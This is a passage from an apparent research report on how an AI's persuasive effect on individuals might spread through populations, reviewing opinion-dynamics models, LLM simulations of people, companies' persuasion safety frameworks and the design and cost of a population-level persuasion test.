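In the second study, 100 students exchanged opinions in pairs. The researchers tried to make participants dislike some partners, for instance by revealing that the partner had betrayed them in a game. After seeing such a partner's opinion, 8.7% moved away from it, compared with 7.4% when the researchers had not tried to create dislike. The difference was not statistically significant.

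The evidence about distance is stronger than the evidence about dislike. Partners in the disliking condition still got an average likeability rating of 57, where 50 is neutral, compared with 60 in the other condition. Takács and colleagues also deliberately left out group labels, and they acknowledge that group identity may be what triggers repulsion. The students saw anonymous numbers, which is very different from a Republican reading a Democrat's post.

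Keijzer, Mäs and Flache (2024), in *Polarization on Social Media*, came closer to that situation. They recruited people on Facebook and showed them arguments from different ideological positions. People moved towards the arguments, but less so when the source seemed ideologically different. The study found weak evidence of repulsion, and only at very large disagreements.

Takács and colleagues found no sign of bounded confidence either. If people ignored distant opinions, those furthest from their partner would be the most likely to keep their opinion unchanged. In the second study, 75% of people in the quarter closest to their partner did not change their opinion, compared with 51% in both the second quarter and the more distant half.

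They also found that shifts were far smaller after a second round of influence than after the first, which matters for amplification. Under plain averaging, someone who moves a third of the way towards an opinion the first time should move two thirds as far the second time. The much smaller second shifts fit the Friedkin-Johnsen model better, because in that model people's attachment to their starting opinions limits how far they move. A simulation with constant attention shares and no such attachment will therefore probably exaggerate the effect of repeated exposure.

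### Which reversals survive

If repulsion is rare, we should expect few people to react like Ben, who resented hearing a chatbot's arguments second-hand and dropped ten points. The other reversals can happen without repulsion, but some depend on assumptions that the same experiments cast doubt on.

The bounded-confidence reversal happens only if Ben stops responding to Anna once her opinion has moved too far from his. The laboratory results count against this, but participants in those studies had to look at the other person's opinion. In the first study, participants liked the other person about 0.29 points less for each point of disagreement. If friends who like each other less also meet less, a persuader that moves Anna quickly could still cut her off from Ben. A model with fixed friendships leaves out this effect.

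The busy-bot result depends on the assumption that people who agree on nothing cannot influence each other. The Facebook experiment supports a weaker version, in which dissimilar people influence each other less. Even a little influence between them could eventually let the belief spread, so the reversal might only be temporary.

Displaced influence is the least doubtful of these mechanisms because it assumes only ordinary averaging. Differences in what people are willing to repeat also don't depend on repulsion or bounded confidence. But a sufficiently long trial with individuals can detect displaced influence, so evidence against repulsion and bounded confidence weakens the case for using whole-population tests to find sign reversals, though not for using them to measure how far an effect spreads.

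### Numbers that data cannot separate

Suppose Ben talks to Carla and his opinion doesn't change. He may be stubborn, he may pay little attention to Carla, her opinion may be too far from his, or another friend may have argued the opposite. An experimenter can separate these explanations by pairing Ben with people whose opinions are closer to or further from his and repeating the conversations. A researcher with platform data can't arrange these comparisons, because the data include only conversations that people chose to have.

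People who read the same news can appear to influence each other. Suppose Anna and Ben both hold an opinion of 0.40 and read the same newspaper, which argues for 0.90 and moves each reader a fifth of the way there. Ben reads it on Monday and rises to 0.50, and Anna does the same on Tuesday. Someone who sees only their opinions will conclude that Anna fully adopted Ben's, even if the two have never spoken.

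People's choice of friends can also hide a confidence limit, the distance beyond which they ignore other people's opinions. If people avoid those they disagree with, the data will contain few conversations across that distance, and a population that ignores distant opinions will look the same as one that never encounters them. An AI that talks to everybody would have little effect on people whose opinions are far from the one it argues for in the first population, but could have a large effect on them in the second.

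A record of an exchange may not show whether it moved people's opinions closer together or further apart. Keuchenius, Törnberg and Uitermark, in *Echo Chambers Are Defined by Conflict, Not Isolation*, point out that empirical studies of echo chambers have not distinguished negative interactions from positive ones. A model that treats every reply as attention gives insults and endorsements the same weight.

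Coarse measurements, such as yes-or-no answers, lose still more information. *Approximate Simulation-Based Verification of Compatibility of the Friedkin-Johnsen Model with Binary Observations* (Xing, Raghavan and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to check whether a given set of stubbornness values and starting opinions could have produced a series of such answers, but passing this check doesn't show that the values are right.

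The earlier example of a population that starts at 0.4 with an AI at 1 shows the difficulty. If people answer "yes" above 0.5, populations that put a weight of 0.3 or 0.5 on their starting opinion both answer "no" forever, although the first moves twice as far as the second. The population with a weight of 0.1 first answers "yes" in the fifth round. A survey that stopped after four rounds would get the same answers from all three, even though the largest long-run shift is more than six times the smallest.

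A first survey may also fail to measure people's fixed opinions. Proskurnikov and Tempo note that the fixed opinion in the Friedkin-Johnsen model can differ from a person's initial opinion and may come from the media. Someone whose fixed opinion is 0.6 might report 0.4 in the first survey because of an unusual conversation, and already be moving back toward 0.6. A model that treats 0.4 as the fixed opinion would then count that return as an effect of the AI.

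Long records of the same people's opinions would help, but they are scarce. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* notes that most surveys are single snapshots or too infrequent, laboratory experiments are small and artificial, and social media data are noisy and hard to match to a well-defined network. Outside events also keep affecting opinions on platforms such as Weibo. The paper proposes using language models to generate the missing data. Such data can help researchers debug a fitting method, but using them to validate a model of people would assume that the simulated agents behave like people, which is what needs to be tested.

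### Language models as stand-ins for people

Simulated people are often too easy to persuade. In *Green Bots versus Red Bots*, Al Ali, Muntean and colleagues (2026) ran 1,080 dialogues between agents with different personalities and found that beliefs shifted more than in human baselines. Their simulated partisans were also more alike than real ones. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025) found that 266 participants barely changed their opinions after talking with a chatbot, while the chatbot's stance moved considerably closer to the participant's. Language models may therefore be poor substitutes for a human audience, and a persuader built from one may not stay stubborn.

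If simulated people change their opinions more than real people do, the error can compound as they influence each other. Suppose each real person an AI persuades passes on 30% of the effect to someone else, who passes on 30% of that, and so on. The total effect is 1/(1 − 0.3), or about 1.4 times the direct effect. If simulated people are twice as responsive both to the AI and to each other, the direct effect doubles and each person passes on 60%, which raises the multiplier to 2.5. The simulated total is then 3.5 times the real one.

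Some of the movement isn't a response to other agents at all. Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025), in *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, had pairs of agents discuss 12 statements for five rounds. They described each change in an agent's opinion, xᵢ, on a scale from −2 to 2, as a sum of four pulls plus noise:

change = a(xⱼ − xᵢ) + c(b − xᵢ) + g(2 − xᵢ) + k(x₁ − xᵢ)

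The first pull is towards the partner's current opinion, xⱼ, and is the only one that represents real interaction. The second is a topic bias towards the model's own default opinion, b. The third is an agreement bias towards endorsing any statement. The fourth is an anchoring bias towards the first speaker's opening opinion, x₁, and applies only to the agent that speaks second. All four can fade as the conversation continues.

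Asking about each statement and its negation separates the topic bias from the agreement bias. If an agent has only a topic bias and is drawn to 1 on "abortions should be legal", it is drawn to −1 on "abortions should not be legal", whereas an agent with only an agreement bias is drawn upwards on both.

For most of the six models, the topic bias had the largest effect, followed by interaction. Opinions usually converged after a round or two. Brockers and colleagues then fine-tuned one model on Telegram messages about climate change, and its default opinion moved towards the views in those messages. A simulated chatbot can therefore look persuasive just because it argues for what the simulated public would have come to believe anyway.

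Drift towards agreement also appears in larger groups. In *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* (Cau, Failla and Rossetti, 2026), 100 agents debated whether a ship remains the same ship after all its parts have been replaced. In one condition, 90 agents strongly disagreed, 10 strongly agreed, and the network gave the two sides as much contact as possible. Under these conditions, groups of Llama 3.2 agents still moved towards agreement. Groups of Gemma 3 agents hardly changed until the researchers told them what their neighbours thought, and then they moved towards agreement too.

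These runs used only the positive form of the statement, so the drift could reflect a view about ships as well as a habit of agreeing. The rules also built in repulsion, making an agent that rejected an argument move one step away from its partner. Experiments with people have barely found this reaction. Cau and colleagues did not compare their simulated populations with human groups.

Choosing a different language model can change the result completely. In *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026) put groups of ten agents through the same discussion of electric-car subsidies. In a control, the agents answered the same survey 20 times without discussion. The standard deviation of opinions, on a scale from −1 to 1, started at 0.47.

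| Language model | Final spread with discussion | Final spread without discussion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.16 | 0.14 |

The control shows that the Claude Opus 5 agents would have agreed even without discussion, so their agreement isn't evidence that they persuaded each other. Discussion kept the Claude Sonnet 5 agents further apart than they would otherwise have been, although their spread still fell from its starting value. The control also removed the task of writing statements, so it doesn't isolate the effect of reading other agents' views. It does show why comparing opinions before and after a simulated discussion isn't enough to measure the discussion's effect.

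### Simulated groups against human groups

*DEBATE* (2025) is the largest direct comparison of simulated and real discussions. Chuang, Tu and colleagues recruited 2,832 people in 708 groups of four. Each person privately reported an opinion, talked to each of the other three in turn, and reported again. The researchers then gave language models each participant's demographics, initial opinion and first post, and had these "digital twins" repeat the discussion.

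On the seven topics used for the main comparison, the spread of opinion within human groups barely changed on average, but it fell substantially in the simulated groups. Replacing human messages with generated ones also made every model worse at matching participants' stances. For GPT-5 mini, the average error rose from 1.04 to 1.28 on a scale five points wide. Errors in early messages evidently carried over into later ones.

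Training on human conversations helped. On topics left out of training, one method reduced a small Llama model's error in full conversations from 1.68 to 1.36 and made its groups converge much less. This group-level improvement is encouraging because the model was trained to write or prefer the next human message, not to predict the group's final opinions. But a forecast of no convergence in any group would also have done well here, and a useful simulation needs to beat that forecast.

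The human results are also a problem for simple models. The curve from Takács and colleagues' first study predicts that two people 50 points apart will each move about 10 points, leaving them 30 apart after one exchange, so three conversations should produce clear convergence. Chuang and colleagues' six-point scale may hide some small changes, and their topics were more controversial. But the curve, which was measured on students looking at single opinions, still seems to overpredict how much a real discussion brings people together.

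### A more realistic simulated person

In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) tried to build a better simulated person. Their framework, PersuasionTrace, records a person's belief after every message from a persuader. In the simulation, a language model divides each message into separate claims. Each claim then adjusts the probabilities in a small network of related beliefs, and the language model writes a reply based on the updated probabilities.

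Another language model rated how human the conversations and belief changes looked, scoring this explicit belief model 81 out of 100, real people 80, and a plain language model about 65. In a second test, Moore and colleagues matched simulated and real people with similar starting beliefs, then compared their final beliefs and the changes along the way. The average error was 0.143 for the explicit model, 0.145 for the plain one, and 0.151 when one real person served as the prediction for another. This test covered only one proposition, and Moore and colleagues treat it as a pilot. The judge rated the explicit model as clearly more human than the plain one, but there is little evidence yet that it predicts a person's beliefs better.

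The difference still strongly affected how the persuaders ranked. A "naive" persuader that only repeated that the proposition was true or false ranked second of six against the plain language model, ahead of most of the frontier models, but last against the explicit one. In one case, repetition moved the plain model's support for internet censorship from 0.03 to 0.92, while GPT-5's arguments against the same starting view had almost no effect.

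Moore and colleagues assume that repetition wouldn't persuade people, which seems reasonable for four short messages. A company that used the plain model to screen persuaders could therefore rank them badly wrong before simulating any social influence.

Real participants also differed widely from each other. Moore and colleagues sorted them into a group of 44 who moved by an average of 0.04 and a group of 40 who moved by an average of 0.44, mostly early on, and then drifted partly back. The method divides any sample into the requested number of groups, so the participants may instead form a continuum. Either way, a simulated population in which everyone moves by the average of 0.23 would represent them poorly.

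### Opponents, events and changing friendships

Even an accurate model of people can fail if their surroundings change. *Understanding Online Polarization Through Human-Agent Interaction in a Synthetic LLM-Based Social Network* (2025) points to models in which people change their social ties and algorithms amplify some content. Most models with stubborn agents keep the ties and the amplification fixed. If Anna's feed shows her more of whatever she last agreed with, an AI that changes her opinion also changes which sources she sees later.

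Campaigns also respond to each other. In *Language models are persuasive*, Stafford argues that anyone persuaded in one direction will probably meet persuasion in the other, especially during an election, and that whatever led them to their original belief is likely to influence them again. The models can represent the opposing persuasion as a second stubborn agent and the pull of the original belief as attachment to a starting opinion, but they can't predict how strongly a rival will respond.

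In the voter model, for example, raising one side's strength from 20 to 30 gained it 10 points of average support. That side loses those points if its opponents also go from 20 to 30. The AI then has no lasting effect on average support, although a trial of its conversations would still give the same result.

Opinions may also never settle, because new events arrive before people have finished responding to earlier ones. A forecast for a fixed date is then more useful than one for the long run. In the averaging example, the population completes about 79% of its long-run shift in ten rounds when the weight on the starting opinion is 0.1, but only 40% when that weight is zero.

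### Useful models with poor forecasts

A model can forecast opinion poorly and still estimate an AI's effect fairly well. Suppose an unexpected event raises everybody's starting opinion from 0.4 to 0.5. In the averaging example with a weight of 0.3 on that opinion, a forecast of the population's average with the AI would be wrong by about 9 points on a 100-point scale. But the estimate of the AI's effect would be wrong by only about 1 point (6.3 instead of 5.2), because the event raises opinion by similar amounts with and without the AI. Near a tipping point, the estimate of the effect can be badly wrong too, because a small event can decide whether the AI changes almost everyone's opinion or hardly anyone's.

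A model can also show researchers what to measure. In *Person-to-person opinion dynamics*, Adams, White and Araujo (2022) argue that a model must make verifiable predictions to have scientific value, and they designed an online game to test one. That standard is right for models meant for forecasting but a little harsh on models used to plan experiments.

Keijzer and colleagues give a good example of the second use. Their simulations showed that shielding people from foreign opinions could either increase or reduce polarization, depending on how people respond to disagreement, so the researchers knew to measure that response in Facebook users. With the measured values, the model predicted that less shielding would reduce polarization. The prediction still needs a test on a real platform, but the disagreement is now about something researchers can measure. A model can rank only the quantities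 it contains, so one with fixed friendships can't show that losing friendships matters most.

### What a successful prediction would look like

Nearly every model predicts that people will move towards a persuasive AI, so getting the direction right is weak evidence that a model is accurate. A convincing forecast would give the size of the population shift by a stated date, with a margin of error, for groups whose results the researchers had not used to choose the model or set its parameters. It would also need to be more accurate than two simple forecasts, that discussion changes nothing and that the population shift equals the per-conversation shift multiplied by reach.

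Suppose chatbot A moves individuals by 8 points in a trial and chatbot B by 5, and a tenth of one population uses A while a tenth of another uses B. Multiplying each effect by the share of people using the chatbot predicts population shifts of 0.8 points for A and 0.5 for B. A model might predict 0.9 and 1.3 because people repeat B's arguments more readily. If the observed shifts are 0.9 and 1.4, with errors of about 0.1, the model has correctly predicted that B shifts its population more, which the individual trial did not show. With errors of 0.6, the same observations would hardly distinguish between the two forecasts.

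The model should also predict how opinions are distributed, because it could get the average right and still miss a split into two camps. And it should work on a new topic and with a new persuader without refitting. Stewart and colleagues' predictions for their voting game met part of this standard, but the players voted for money and the bots made no arguments. No model has yet passed the equivalent test with a persuasive AI and people's own political opinions.

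## How a population-level persuasion test could be built

Official rules for persuasive AI tend to describe a danger to whole populations, but companies' tests measure changes in individuals. A population-level test would need data on what people pass on to each other, several opinion models instead of one, and a large experiment with human groups.

### What companies and regulators measure now

OpenAI originally tracked persuasion as one of four risk categories in its Preparedness Framework, which it uses to judge whether a new model could cause severe harm. The company removed persuasion in April 2025, when it published *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), as Fortune (2025) reported. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the company's explanation that many of the problems need "solutions at a systemic or societal level" and that persuasion does not fit its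 definition of severe harm. He found this explanation unconvincing.

OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets Californian and European law, lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm from cyber-attacks, weapons and loss of control, but it does not yet do this for manipulation and sets out no risk tiers for it. It thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing models beforehand. Its definition of systemic risk includes contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses in a single incident, which is hard to apply to an opinion that drifts by a point over several months.

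Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the critical level for this threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, over the course of people's interactions with it, so that severe harm becomes more likely. Google calls this level exploratory. Google DeepMind (2026) describes an experiment that randomly assigns people to a baseline without AI or to one of two kinds of AI steering, then measures their attitudes and behaviour. The unit of measurement is therefore a person who has used the model.

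Google considers the scale of a release only once a model has reached the critical level. Below that level, it treats the risk as acceptable however many people use the model, so a weakly persuasive model with a billion users would pass. Google also recommends only moderate security for models at the critical level, partly because it expects "social defenses" against large-scale misuse to work. Experiments on individual users can't test that expectation, because it concerns how a whole population responds.

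Companies that sign the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI (GPAI), must assess harmful manipulation, which the code defines partly as targeting "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers". The code lists the number of users and the vulnerability of the social environment as sources of risk. However, signatories must define their risk tiers by what a model can do, and they can choose whether to add estimates of the resulting risk. The code accepts simulations as a form of evaluation, so companies could run a population-level test under it, but they don't have to.

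The code exempts a company from giving independent evaluators access to a model that it considers at least as safe as an earlier one. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the earlier one on relevant lightweight benchmarks, within a small margin. If those benchmarks measure how well a model persuades individuals, a new model that scores lower but shifts a population's opinions more could still qualify, unless the company already had reason to expect the larger effect.

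### Shanghai's simulated voters

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2025) sets a numerical warning line for persuasion. One AI model, the influencer, tries to change one voter's mind about an issue such as nuclear power. The voter is either a person or another language model, and rates their agreement from 1 to 10 before and after the conversation. The influencer succeeds if the rating moves at all in the intended direction. An influencer that succeeds more than 60% of the time enters a "yellow zone", where the laboratory recommends safety reviews and restrictions.

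The unit here is a single conversation, and a shift of one point counts as much as a shift of eight. The laboratory also reports an average shift, but this seems to leave out people who didn't move or who moved the other way. For Qwen 2.5 72B, the average among human voters is 1.83 points, with a standard deviation of 1.42. But only 41% of people moved as intended and about 28% moved away, so an average of 1.83 across everyone would require a standard deviation of at least 2.8. If the 1.83 covers only the successes, the average for everyone is below 0.5. An opinion model would need that lower figure, along with the shifts of the people who moved away.

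The simulated voters were also easier to persuade than people, with a success rate of 76% compared with 51% for people. This difference would matter less if the influencers ranked in the same order with both audiences. The laboratory does find a similar trend across models, with at least one large exception. Of the nine models tested on both audiences, GPT-4o had the second-highest success rate with simulated voters and the second-lowest with people.

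Even two tests with simulated voters can produce different rankings. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested ten newer models in version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. ByteDance's Doubao Seed 1.8 had the lowest success rate at reversing attitudes (82.2%) and the highest at changing votes (94.4%). Every model exceeded 60% on both tests, so the 2025 warning line would no longer separate them.

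The 2025 report acknowledges that a test with a single short session can't fully assess mass manipulation. It recommends long-term tests with many agents and in real deployments, but doesn't include a design for one.

### Measuring responses and what people pass on

Suppose a company wants to compare two AI models, A and B. It could begin with an ordinary randomised trial, but recruit enough people at each starting opinion to plot how the persuasive effect varies with starting opinion, instead of reporting one average. If it divides starting opinions into five bands, it needs about five times as many people as an ordinary trial to estimate the effect in each band as precisely as that trial estimates the overall average.

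Some participants should come back for a second and third conversation, because the first shift predicts later ones poorly. Others should first learn how many people around them support the policy, because such information made group behaviour predictable in the voting and naming games.

The next step is to measure how much of the AI's effect users pass on to other people. Each user could bring a friend who hasn't talked to the AI, and the two could discuss the issue after the user's chat. In a control group, the user would have a neutral chat instead. If the AI raises users' support for a position by 10 points, and after the discussion the users are still up 8 points while their friends are up 2, then the friends have picked up a fifth of the original effect and talked the users out of another fifth.

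This measures what happens when people have been told to talk about the issue. At home, the user might never mention it, so the company also needs a follow-up survey of how often the subject comes up. If only one user in four raises it, and with one friend, the pass-on rate falls from 0.2 to 0.05. The company should measure the pass-on rate separately for each model and each side of the issue, because people seem more willing to repeat some arguments than others.

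### Running several models

The company would then put these measurements into several opinion models. A reasonable set would include a Friedkin-Johnsen model, a bounded-confidence model, a model with a tipping point and one in which friendships change. If a parameter is still uncertain, the company should run the model across all of that parameter's plausible values. It can discard settings that contradict what people did in the experiments, such as those in which three short conversations bring every group to agreement.

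Each run needs a matching run without the AI. Both should have the same people, starting opinions, friendships and random draws, so that a chance encounter in one run doesn't look like an effect of the AI. The company also has to decide what people in the matching run do with the time they would have spent with the chatbot. If they would have listened to a campaigner, leaving the campaigner out could give the AI's estimated effect the wrong sign.

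A third run could remove the AI halfway through to test whether its effect is reversible. Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI treats the dangers of persuasion as "mundane and reversible" and doubts that they will stay that way. If opinions drift back in the Friedkin-Johnsen model but not in the one with a tipping point, the company shouldn't assume that it can undo the damage by withdrawing the AI.

A simple calculation shows what the measurements contribute. Suppose A moves each user by 8 points and B by 6, and a tenth of the population uses whichever model the company releases. If people pass on a share r of every change, the multiplier from the earlier example of compounding errors gives

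population shift = reach × shift per user / (1 − r)

If every value of r in the ranges below is equally likely, the results are:

| Plausible pass-on rates | Population shift from A | Population shift from B | Runs in which B has the larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 0 to 0.4; B: 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.8 to 1.3 points | 0.75 to 1.5 points | 50% |
| A: 0.1 to 0.2; B: 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.9 to 1.0 points | 1.0 to 1.2 points | 100% |

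The company can determine from the simulation which model to worry about only with the narrower ranges in the second row, and even then only within this one formula. Getting those narrower ranges would require experiments with people, because running more simulations can't narrow them.

### What the results should include

For each opinion model, the company should report the change in the population's average opinion, in the spread of opinions, and in the chance of a majority. It should also report how often A and B rank in the opposite order from the trial on individuals.

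The chance of a majority matters because a small shift in support can decide a contest if it is close enough. Suppose support for a proposal would average 48% without the AI, and events before the vote make it vary with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the outcomes follow a bell curve, the proposal has a 16% chance of passing. An AI that adds one point raises this to 31%. If support would average 40% without the AI, adding one point makes practically no difference to the chance of passing.

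The share of runs in which A and B swap places depends on which opinion models the company included, so it isn't the probability that they would swap places in the real world. Adding a second bounded-confidence model might double the share without any new evidence. The company should therefore report the share for each model separately, so that readers who doubt that people ignore opinions far from their own can set aside the bounded-confidence runs.

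### What it costs to check a prediction

The last step is to test one of the predictions on people. Researchers would randomly assign whole groups to have the AI or not, let the members talk to each other for some weeks, and then survey everyone, including those who never used it. The number of people needed in each arm of the experiment is approximately

n = [2(z₁ + z₂)² / d²] × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here d is the smallest effect the experiment should be able to detect, in standard deviations. For the usual two-sided test at the 5% level, z₁ is 1.96. For 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d if it exists, z₂ is 0.84. The first bracket gives the number of people needed if they are all independent. The second, called the design effect, corrects for how much members of a group resemble each other. The group size is m, and ρ is the within-group correlation, the share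 of variation in opinion that comes from differences between groups.

Eight weeks with a covert chatbot moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations. Detecting an effect of that size requires 15.7/0.034², or about 13,600 independent people per arm. With groups of 50 and an intraclass correlation (ρ) of 0.02, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.02 = 1.98, which raises the requirement to about 26,900 people per arm.

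| Effect to detect (standard deviations) | Independent people per arm | Groups of 50, ρ = 0.02 | Groups of 50, ρ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.034 | 13,600 | 26,900 | 80,100 |
| 0.10 | 1,570 | 3,110 | 9,260 |
| 0.20 | 390 | 780 | 2,320 |

The formula assumes arms of equal size, groups of equal size, the same variation in both arms, no contact between groups and no dropouts. It also assumes a single comparison of the final averages, with enough groups for those averages to follow a bell curve. Two arms of 26,900 people give a total of 53,800 participants in 1,076 groups. At an assumed $20 per participant, the test would cost about $1.1 million, excluding staff and the AI.

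Asking people their opinions beforehand can reduce the number of people the test needs. If opinions before and after have a correlation of 0.8, adjusting for the earlier answers removes 64% of the variance. If it removes the same share within and between groups, the test needs about 9,700 people per arm instead of 26,900.

But the discussions themselves could increase the number of groups needed. When people persuade each other, members of a group become more alike and ρ rises, so 0.02 may be far too low by the end of the experiment. If every group reached complete agreement, ρ would be 1 and each group would count as one observation, so the experiment would need about 13,600 groups per arm. Even if ρ stayed at 0.02, each arm would need at least about 270 groups, however many people each group contained.

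Ranking two AI models requires even more people. If one shifts opinion by 0.034 standard deviations and the other by 0.051, detecting the difference of 0.017 takes about 107,500 people per arm.

A sensible first check would therefore look for a larger effect. Researchers could recruit groups of ten friends and give five people in each group an openly persuasive conversation, the kind that moved people by 0.36 standard deviations in the eight-week experiment. Suppose the opinion model predicts that the other five will move by 0.1 standard deviations, while a forecast without spillover predicts that they won't move at all. If ρ is 0.02, distinguishing these predictions would take about 340 groups per arm, or 6,800 people in total, about as many as took part in the trials against champion debaters. This would test whether persuasion spreads, but not which of two AI models has the larger long-run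 effect.

The test also raises an ethical problem because it can influence people who never agreed to take part. Researchers can tell participants afterwards what the AI was doing and correct anything false, but they can't easily do the same for a participant's mother who heard the argument over dinner. This is a good reason to give the AI only accurate arguments and to choose an issue with no upcoming vote.

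### Whether the shift is a property of the model

One reason to measure persuasion across a population is that the harm would occur at that level, which in an election means the total vote. The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk partly by a model's reach and its effects on society as a whole. A company that tests only individuals still needs a model to get from its result to the danger it is supposed to assess. If it doesn't choose one explicitly, it will probably multiply the result by the number of users, which is an implicit model.

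Others can reasonably object that the population shift isn't a capability of the AI. The same chatbot could have a large effect in a country where friends often talk about politics and a small one where they don't. An unchanged model could pass the test in March and fail it in October because an election campaign had begun. Before release, the developer doesn't know how many people will use the model or what rival campaigns will do, and if it publishes the model's weights, it may never know. OpenAI's preference for monitoring after release makes more sense given these problems.

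A more worrying objection is that a company could choose its assumptions to get the result it wanted. In the earlier averaging example, the long-run shift was 0.186 with a weight of 0.1 on people's starting opinions and 0.063 with a weight of 0.3. If the safety limit were 0.10, a company could pass its model by choosing a weight of 0.3, and a campaigner who wanted the model banned could fail it by choosing 0.1.

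Tests on individuals also leave room for such choices. A company that wanted Doubao to look harmless could report the attitude test and leave out the voting test. But these tests involve fewer choices, and another laboratory can repeat the trial to check the result within weeks. A population-level result can't be checked this way, because nobody can rerun the same country without the AI.

To make it harder to choose a convenient answer, a regulator could fix the set of opinion models and the allowed ranges before anyone tests the AI, have an independent group run the simulations, and require the company to publish the highest result as well as the middle one. Someone would still have to choose the ranges. If they are very wide, the results for almost every AI will include both harmless and dangerous outcomes, and the company will learn nothing from the test.

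### Reporting both measures

The per-conversation shift and the population shift measure different things, and there is a good case for reporting both separately. A combined score would hide that the first comes from a controlled experiment while the second depends on several contestable assumptions. For now, the individual result should probably count for more when comparing AI models, unless the population result reverses their ranking and an experiment with people has found the reason, such as a difference in what people repeat.

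The company also doesn't need to forecast how many people will use its model. It can turn the calculation round and state how many users it would take to exceed a limit. Suppose the limit is a population shift of one point, and the AI moves each user by 8 points. Using the same formula as before,

reach at the limit = (1 − r) / 8

With no spillover, the shift reaches one point when 12.5% of the population uses the AI for conversations of this kind. If people pass on half of the effect, the shift reaches one point when about 6% do. A cautious company would review its decision as use approached 6%.

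This would fit the EU code quite well. Companies must already report the foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for releasing a model would no longer hold, and monitor the model after release. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* describes a July meeting at which the European Commission's AI Office discussed how information on real-world use could complement pre-release evaluations. The useful figure would be the number of people who discuss the issue with the AI, which may be far smaller than its total number of users.

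A company could measure the population shift more directly than by monitoring use if it released a feature in randomly chosen towns first and surveyed residents of all the towns, whether or not they had used it. It would need several hundred towns to detect a very small effect, and the comparison would be less clean because people in different towns talk to each other. But the company would observe real friends over months, and it could find out whether the AI's effect was spreading before everyone had access to the feature.
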